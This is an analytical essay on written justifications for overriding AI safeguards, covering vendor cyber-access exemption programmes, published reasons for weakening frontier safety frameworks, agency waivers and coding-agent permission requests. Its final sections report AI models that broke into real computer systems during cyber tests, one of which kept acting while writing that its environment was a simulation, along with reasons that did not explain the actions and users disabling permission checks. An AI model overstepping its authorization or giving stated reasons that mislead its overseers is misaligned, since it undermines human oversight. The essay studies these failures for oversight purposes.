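The written reason seems to matter least at Microsoft. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, but only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to turn the filter off. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum, Bell (2026) described a startup whose work involved sensitive material that the filter might block. Microsoft rejected its application, giving only the reason "Unmanaged". Microsoft also wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer, so a better account of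 the startup's work would probably have made no difference.

Microsoft's form for changing abuse monitoring relies on tick-boxes. In 2025, one box committed the customer to "systems and measures" for following Microsoft's code of conduct. Eight (2025), in *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, asked what those measures were and what risks another box required the customer to acknowledge. A Microsoft moderator listed filters, logs, access limits and an incident plan, and explained that ticking the second box meant accepting full responsibility for catching misuse. A customer could have ticked both boxes without asking, and the completed form would have looked the same.

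Microsoft's reviewers may read such a form quickly, but customers still wait. Microsoft's target is 5 to 10 business days. *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025) quotes an email in which the company's "Gating Team" promised a review within about 10 business days.

### What a written reason adds if the applicant may be lying

A criminal can describe an admirable project as easily as an honest researcher can, and an AI model can write the description for either. In the simple model, writing the description adds a few minutes to c. Identity checks and monitoring both work without a written reason. Identity checks raise L, because a company can ban or sue a known person, while an anonymous person can open another account. Monitoring raises q, the chance that someone notices the misuse.

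Limits on what approved users can do also don't depend on a written justification, so they hold even if the applicant lied on the form. Anthropic distinguishes dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities, from uses with almost no defensive value, such as writing ransomware. In its September approval email, it told a customer that blocks on ransomware would stay. The programme also keeps filters on other subjects, such as biology.

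The written reason could be more useful after approval, as a commitment the AI company can enforce. Organizations that join OpenAI's programme guarantee that their answers are true and promise to report any important change. Under OpenAI's terms, a false answer or an unreported change is a material breach of contract, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund. These penalties give a company with money and a reputation a reason to be accurate, but they do little to deter someone who applies with a stolen passport. The commitment also adds little to OpenAI's power to end access, because the terms already let OpenAI do that whenever it thinks its security requires it.

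A customer's description of its use cases also gives the company a basis for narrowing access. In September, before it introduced tiers, Anthropic sent a customer the approval email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which the customer published. The email limited the approval to "the use cases you described", and Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or revoke it for anything else.

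Suppose a firm wrote in its application that it would test its own payroll software, then began probing a hospital's network. A reviewer who read only the conversation might take it for an ordinary authorized test, but one who also read the application would see the mismatch. If the firm had written only "security testing", the description would have covered both activities. Applicants therefore have a reason to be vague, and a company that wants to use their descriptions to catch such mismatches should send vague ones back.

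Even stock text can limit a customer if it sets a condition. *Azure Open AI*, a post about an older Microsoft form, quotes a preset chatbot use case that ended with "Limited to internal users only". The customer worried about breaking this condition when people outside the company started using its bot. The preset text included no reasons particular to the customer, but it set a limit that someone could check.

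It isn't clear how closely the companies compare customers' later activity with the descriptions they gave. Anthropic's email listed broad activities that its filters would no longer block by default, such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward). This suggests Anthropic loosened its filters for a standard category of work, so a customer's narrower description would matter only if someone consulted it. Since October, the approved tier has determined what the filters allow.

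In Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organization can add only members of the team it named when it applied. An administrator can enforce this limit by checking names against a list, which is much easier than checking conversations against the written justification.

Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. That is fair to honest people who forgot a document, but it also gives dishonest ones repeated chances to improve their story. This is less of a problem because Anthropic emphasizes evidence it can check over the written justification.

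### Approvals that continue as models change

Organizations in Anthropic's lowest tier must replace their API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they must stop using long-lived keys. A stolen key therefore soon stops working, but the approval itself has no stated end date, so a customer could still be relying on a description of work that finished a year ago.

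Each of Anthropic's tiers also includes new models as the company releases them. The danger is that an approval can become outdated, as AISI's approval of internet access for its cyber tests did. Anthropic can review a customer's access at any time, but its published rules don't require a review when a new model comes out.

OpenAI's approvals carry over less automatically. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, reduces refusals on some older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, requires an additional approval. In OpenAI's Codex app, users also have to turn on a switch before making a request. The switch is off by default, so an approved user doing ordinary work keeps the standard safeguards.

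Monitoring varies too. In *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT described Anthropic's programme as closer monitoring in exchange for access without filters, although some filters remain. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organizations that are already exempt from data retention for its most capable models can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic presumably couldn't search those organizations' old conversations the way it searched its contractors' chats after finding the gap in its biological filters.

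Microsoft customers can apply on separate forms to loosen both the filter and the monitoring that might reveal misuse. According to a mirrored copy of Microsoft's documentation, abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. A reviewer considering either form should therefore know whether the customer has submitted the other. An older Microsoft page, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, said the company might ask customers to verify their uses again. Doing this regularly could catch outdated descriptions.

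### Missing figures

None of the three companies appears to publish how many customers apply, how many it approves or how many of those approved misuse their access. The closest figure is for Project Glasswing, an Anthropic partnership that gave organizations early access to a powerful model for securing software. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported in June that the partnership was growing from around 50 organizations to about 200. The figure doesn't cover refusals or misuse.

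Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the programmes keep dangerous people out or mainly delay honest ones. To learn how much the written reasons help, a company would have to count the applications it refused because of them and the approvals it withdrew because a customer's activity didn't match what they had written. If both numbers were close to zero, the company could probably shorten that part of the form without losing much.

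### What the process costs legitimate users

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, gives a software developer's view of the application process. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they worked on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer looked at the exemption rules and objected to waiting several business days, handing over an ID document and giving up any data-retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval.

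None of these complaints were about writing the description. Several days is a long time to wait for a one-line fix, even if the form is short. In the simple model, this is a case where the requirement deters a good override.

The objections were mostly accurate. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days, though the company now aims for two days for Defense Access. The data-retention complaint was too broad, since organizations with the right exemption can keep zero data retention. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations that had it.

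The developer turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weights model (anyone can download its weights) running on European servers. It demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. The developer argued that criminals use models without safeguards, so Anthropic's restrictions mainly hurt defenders. The post offers no evidence of what criminals use, and an open model that can handle a one-line fix may be much less useful for a difficult attack. But in this case the restrictions reduced safety as well as convenience, because a legitimate user moved security work to a service that Anthropic can't monitor.

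Identity checks can also deny access to honest people. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, then apologized and asked those users to reapply. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI's programme rejected them even though the ID check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. A good written explanation might help a reviewer resolve such a case, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision.

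Anthropic replies that its cyber safeguards are deliberately conservative to limit what malicious users can do, and that it is working to reduce false alarms. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it said that making safeguards strong and precise enough was "a major challenge". OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't stop all misuse, but says that together with its other safeguards they substantially reduce the risk and let it offer powerful tools to more defenders.

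Anthropic also says that people don't need the programme for everyday secure development, including reviewing code and patching known issues. By that standard, the developer should have been able to make the one-line fix without applying. But proving that an attacker could exploit the flaw is the kind of work Anthropic lists under Defense Access. A faster application form would help with that proof, but the fix needed a more precise filter.

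## Published reasons for weakening AI safety policies

Anthropic and Microsoft can weaken a safeguard for one customer by approving an application. A company can also weaken its safeguards for everyone by rewriting its safety framework, the published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to explain such changes publicly.

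### What the laws ask for

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and implement a safety framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

The law doesn't define "material modification", so the company initially decides whether a change counts. The law also sets no standard of quality for the justification, and one vague sentence might be enough. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes an invented reason riskier than an empty one. The UK's comply-or-explain rule has the same gap, and most of the explanations it produced were stock text.

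A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. Nobody outside the company has to approve a change or read the justification. The 30-day limit also lets a company write its reasons after it has decided. In Tetlock's experiments, people at that stage mostly defended the position they had already taken.

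New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required developers to republish a safety protocol after material changes, but not to explain the changes. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and appear to have added the justification clause. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to attach a changelog to every framework update, even if the change is not material, describing "how and why" they changed the framework. They must also give an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office, which can object to their reasons, within five business days. The public may see only a summary, whereas in California the reasons are available to anyone.

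### Changes that companies left unexplained

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind each published a new version, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording. Both revisions came out in 2025, before any of these laws required companies to give a reason.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
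|---|---|---|
| xAI, on telling law enforcement about a threat | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, on its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, on AI that speeds up AI research | Acceleration of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |

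Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They note that a company can weaken its public wording while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice, and that it may have learned that the original commitment was badly designed. But without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from safety.

Google DeepMind announced its revision as a strengthening of the framework. That was partly fair, since the new version added harmful manipulation as a risk. But the new version also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. A company that gives a single justification for a whole revision can therefore explain the additions without mentioning the weakened safeguards. SB 53 seems to allow this. A stricter rule would require a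 reason beside each weakened sentence.

The third row of the table shows how a company could avoid a duty to justify modifications. While the threshold mentioned doubling, a company that wanted to act only at a threefold acceleration would have had to edit the text. "Historical rates" is loose enough that the company can reinterpret it without editing anything, so the duty would never apply. The duty therefore gives a company that expects to change its mind a reason to write vaguely from the start.

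There is no evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect, and xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording before the bill became law. But the frameworks were already vague. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the median overall score was 18%.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its implied promise to pause

The best-explained loosening of an AI safety policy so far is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. That implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause, and Anthropic published a long post explaining why.

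The company argued that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, and the political climate had also moved towards competition and growth.

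Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

The central argument was that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, repeats this argument but says the situation "has not yet arisen".

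These reasons differ in quality. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues would have graded the RAND report and the laboratory trial as specific reasons, because a reader can look up the report and ask for the trial's results. The argument about competitors is a forecast that any AI company could use to drop almost any expensive safeguard. It may still be correct, but the explanation depends on it most, and it is the hardest reason to check.

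### What two critics made of them

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as rather negative. They thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a candid report won't. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as the excuse.

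They also argue that Anthropic could have made other commitments instead, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. If competition is the obstacle, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes principles for AI legislation.

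After studying the new policy, Williams and Freund became more positive about it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and the new Risk Reports, which regularly cover the dangers of the company's models.

Anthropic's old promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

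The escape clause in effect required a written justification for a single override. Anthropic changed the default instead by rewriting the policy. It explained that change once, and no longer has to explain why it continues to develop models without the stronger safeguards. Similarly, after NASA accepted foam strikes, the people who wanted to stop had to justify stopping.

The new policy restores some of the burden by requiring each Risk Report to explain whether and why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

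Even this unusually full explanation was incomplete. The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new policy, though they guess that Anthropic had come to see these risks as unlikely to be catastrophic. In July, five months later, the company disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during cyber tests. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, so they don't prove the removal wrong, but readers would have wanted to know the reasons for it.

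### Whether publishing the reasons changed anything

Publishing reasons didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, but it may have stopped other changes, at Anthropic or elsewhere, that someone proposed and then couldn't justify in writing. Those abandoned proposals would leave no public trace. With about a dozen companies, few revisions and no control group, nobody can estimate how many there were.

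Limited evidence suggests that the explanation did more than make the change visible. Readers told Anthropic that two passages in version 3.0 were unclear, and the company rewrote them in version 3.1 about five weeks later. One of the new passages says that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The need to explain the change may also have encouraged Anthropic to introduce the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, since it is easier to announce the loss of one protection while adding another. This is speculation, and Anthropic might have introduced them anyway.

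Publishing the reasons had its clearest effect on Williams and Freund, whose opinion of the change improved. Informed readers could sort the stronger reasons from the weaker ones, which nobody could do for xAI or Google DeepMind. But once one company has published a respectable argument for loosening safeguards, its competitors can copy it. The argument about competitors is especially easy to copy, because each company that uses it makes it more true for the others.

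Anthropic paused nine months after dropping the implied promise to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Removing a commitment therefore doesn't determine how a company will behave. But the policy sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause. Anthropic would have to publish a risk analysis when it released a significantly more capable model, but could otherwise resume whenever it chose.

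### Changes made close to a threshold

Reasons matter most when a company loosens a rule that is about to apply to it. Companies have made several revisions at such moments, often with short explanations.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it required for models that could help someone make biological weapons, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. On its update page, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" of a footnote. In one paragraph of its changelog, it argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

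That is a substantive argument, though a critic could dispute it. The note leaves out the timing. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The company may have concluded that insiders added little risk, or it may have been unable to meet the old standard by the launch. Its stated reason is compatible with both explanations. A justification form could distinguish between them by requiring the company to state what it would have had to do under the old rule.

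The February 2026 rewrite also changed the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop an "affirmative case" setting out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

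Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as that statement. The new Risk Reports cover some of the same material. But the post on version 3.0 addresses this change only through general remarks about ambiguous thresholds, so readers had to connect the two events themselves.

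In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the trigger used to be a model that could "significantly help" the people concerned, and is now one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its changelog, the company wrote that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about, so this phrase is boilerplate that would fit a change to any threshold, in either direction.

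Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the policy in May, so readers could see at once which words had changed. Anthropic gave no more than a phrase of explanation until its August Risk Report, which came out 80 days after the new wording took effect and included a section on the revised threshold. The report says that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one.

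In August 2026, OpenAI said it was revising its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It gave its reasons before finishing the revision. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

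The reason "no longer fits" could justify stricter or looser rules. OpenAI's first steps were strict. It paused training for about two weeks and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which used roughly 20% more computing. Whether the explanation holds up depends on what the revised text requires when a model reaches the critical threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than SB 53's requirement, which a company can satisfy with any reason.

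### How far the law reaches

SB 53 probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision to explain its policy changes, even though all of the 2026 revisions came after the law took effect. Version 3.4 of the policy describes itself as voluntary and says that Anthropic meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. If only that document counts as the company's framework under the law, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to justify weakening its better-known policy.

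The company had also been explaining its revisions since October 2024, well before SB 53. To find out what the law adds, someone would have to follow the compliance documents instead and look for changes that were explained only because the law required it.

A company that keeps two documents also has a reason to put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one and the safest minimum in the other. That isn't necessarily bad, since companies might promise less if every promise carried legal risk. But the legal duty to give reasons may then apply mainly to commitments the company never expected to loosen.

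### What Anthropic's policy requires now

When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, the latest version was still 3.4, from July. Anthropic has different rules for rewriting the policy than for departing from it in practice.

| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the policy | The new text and a record of what changed | By the day it takes effect |
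| A noteworthy change or temporary departure in its safeguards | What happened and how it affects the overall risk | In the next Risk Report |
| A missed or altered Roadmap goal | A discussion of the change or failure | In the next Risk Report |
| A passage removed from the public Risk Report | The fact of the removal and, ideally, a brief reason | In the same report |

Anthropic must say more about a week-long departure from its practices than about a permanent change to the policy. The change log only has to record what changed. The company usually adds its reasons, but the one-phrase entry from May 2026 was enough to satisfy the rule.

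Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so the public may learn of a departure long after it ended. Writers can also discuss only the departures they know about, so the February 2026 report did not mention the contractors' unfiltered access.

One rule limits which reasons are acceptable. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. This is more demanding than accepting any written reason, because it identifies the most tempting bad reason in advance. But "strive" only commits Anthropic to trying, and a company that can't meet a goal can nearly always find another reason to give as well.

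Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. Now it must share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some material was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. That reason is plausible, but fewer employees now get the full text, and employees are among the few people who could notice that a report is wrong.

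In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review. It had not requested one by mid-August, according to The Next Web. Otherwise, the policy requires a full outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the high threshold for automating AI research.

The August report ran to 186 pages, which is a lot for outsiders to read. Zvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to welcome them because they disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. In welcoming them, he assumed the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst facts.

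### METR's check of the written reasons

In one case, outside experts at the nonprofit METR closely reviewed the reasons Anthropic gave in the automated research section of its February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic's standard tests no longer helped, because the models passed most of them. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

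METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with this evidence. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic's report could still have said that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk.

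The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its text described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people still gave a different answer at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and METR noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. From the summaries it saw, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five strongly.

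One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate summary was that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below half and one didn't say. METR also argued that showing a model can't fully automate research isn't enough to show that the risk is low, because AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

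Anthropic reached a sound conclusion but gave inadequate reasons for it. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have let those reasons pass, and one who judged only the reasons might have rejected a sound decision. The doctors in Chicago who scored colleagues' typed reasons could judge only the reasons, because they didn't see the patient's record. METR could also judge the conclusion, because it had other evidence about the same model.

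METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey in response to its review, and prepared an updated review that dropped the objection to that statement. A public reader would have struggled to find some of these faults, because Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR privately. The exchange is good evidence that a capable reader can improve written reasons, though it comes from one section of one report.

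The review was also slow and depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR began on 6 March and sent its finished reviews on 27 April, about seven weeks for a single section. By then the model had been on sale for months, so the review couldn't have delayed its release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. In future reviews, METR wants the company to be able to redact only sensitive details. A reviewer who needs the writer's permission to publish a negative review poses less of a threat, which lowers L in the simple model.

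### Waivers at US federal agencies

US federal agencies must justify in writing any waiver of the required safeguards for AI they use themselves. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights, including testing a system before use, assessing its impact and monitoring it afterwards. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. It uses the term "high-impact AI" for such systems and keeps a similar waiver procedure.

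Under the memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system by making a written determination based on an assessment of that system's risks. The determination must find that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The officer must keep a central list of waivers, reassess them if conditions change significantly, and report each one to OMB within 30 days with the justification and supporting evidence. Agencies must also publish a summary of their waivers and the reasons for them.

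On paper, this requirement is stronger than SB 53. It specifies the acceptable reasons, requires agencies to report them to someone with authority over the agency, and creates a central record, which the IRS lacked for its security exceptions. The main weakness is the second ground, because almost any delay can look unacceptable to the people waiting. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, a conflict of interest much like that of the NASA official who had to assess his own work.

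No government-wide count of waivers appears to be public, and a low count would be hard to interpret because an agency needs a waiver only for systems it treats as high-impact. If officials decide that a system isn't high-impact, the minimum practices don't apply to it. Anyone checking how the rule works would therefore also have to examine those decisions.

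## Reasons written by AI

An official who needs a waiver, or an engineer who wants a filter turned off, can now have a language model write the justification in seconds. The text will be fluent and specific to the case. Reviewers could recognize boilerplate because it fit almost any case, but that clue is disappearing. AI agents now sometimes make the request themselves, asking for permission to go beyond their own restrictions and attaching a reason.

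### What happened to cover letters

Nobody appears to have measured how AI drafting affects override forms. The closest measured case is job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used records of about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employers on the site post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal.

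The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job, using criteria such as whether the freelancer had read the details and avoided boilerplate. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between proposals) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value fit, because higher scores went with more time spent on the application, which predicted that the freelancer would complete the job.

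After ChatGPT's release, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal on Freelancer.com fell sharply, and a high score for tailoring no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with that tool, those with higher scores tended to take less effort.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
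| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Median time from opening the job post to applying | 42 seconds | 26 seconds (from March 2024) |

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, so the real change may be smaller. Employers as a group lost almost nothing because they also paid about 5% less, but a company that approves a bad override gets no similar saving.

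### How far this applies to an override form

Stephenson's theory of court review also relies on the effort behind a text, which AI drafting removes. In the simple model, c falls to about a minute, as it does with a pasted template, but a template is easier to spot than AI writing. If polished writing lets half of careless requests pass examination, the reviewer has to examine nearly one in five requests to deter them, instead of nearly one in ten.

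Employers on Freelancer.com also chose among strangers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the other information on display, such as a freelancer's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A reviewer in the same company can inspect the test environment or ask the engineer about it. Employers also read a cover letter to learn about its writer, whereas an override form describes a plan. If the form states which systems the model can reach, that statement is true or false whoever wrote it. An organization should therefore lose most from AI-written reasons where it relied only on the effort of writing them, and least where someone checks the facts.

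AI drafting could help people with good reasons. The Chicago doctors typed 29 characters on average, and a model could have turned a few facts from the patient's record into something a reviewer could use. It would also make the form worth filling in for an engineer whose justified request saves only 15 minutes. But if a model writes the argument, the engineer may never discover that it is too weak to put into writing. Short factual questions would reduce this problem because they leave a model less to embellish.

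### When an AI agent asks for permission

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a user, often in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's agent Codex can normally edit files in the user's project folder but has no network access. Codex must ask before going further, so the sandbox is a safety default and each approved request overrides it.

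OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) reproduces instructions for the Codex agent to ask for approval before it installs software from the internet, writes to a protected folder or takes a destructive step that the user didn't request. It should attach a one-sentence explanation in a field called "justification". The instructions tell it to consider alternatives that don't need approval, but they also push it towards asking by adding "Do not let these settings or the sandbox deter you" from attempting the task.

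The tool definition in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* doesn't enforce the requirement to give a reason. Only the command is compulsory, so a request with an empty justification would still fit the format. Standing exceptions can also include reasons. One rule that OpenAI uses internally has the justification "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." Most of that restates the rule, but "read-only" is a reason, because a command that only reads can't damage the project.

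Writing a reason takes an AI agent almost no effort, and the agent has no career to protect. The requirement therefore can't work through effort or fear of embarrassment, as it may with people. The written reason can still inform whoever decides whether to loosen the safeguard, if that person reads it.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate could be reasonable. To test whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

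Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the alert fatigue that doctors develop. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated reviewer. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

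Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published data on whether people read the stated reasons. People who overlook a dangerous command probably don't carefully consider the reason given next to it.

Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code proposed. Some of these rejections must have been about design rather than safety. Still, people seem more willing to disagree with a plan than with a single command mid-task, which is another reason to ask for a justification early.

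Many users had also found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly broad rules among OpenAI staff and attributes them to frustration with constant requests. Frequent requests to approve small overrides seem to have led people to make a few very large ones.

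### Stated reasons that don't explain the action

Someone who read the agent's reasons carefully would still have to decide whether to believe them. Anthropic named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment failures behind the 2026 incidents in which its models got into real computer systems. The models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in a way that let them carry on.

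In September, Anthropic published experiments on the model from the most worrying incident, which had written repeatedly that its environment was a simulation. Researchers edited the evidence in the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from various points. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model's stated belief therefore doesn't seem to be why it kept going. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model had written.

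A second model's explanation held up better. The model had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its mistaken assumption had influenced what it did.

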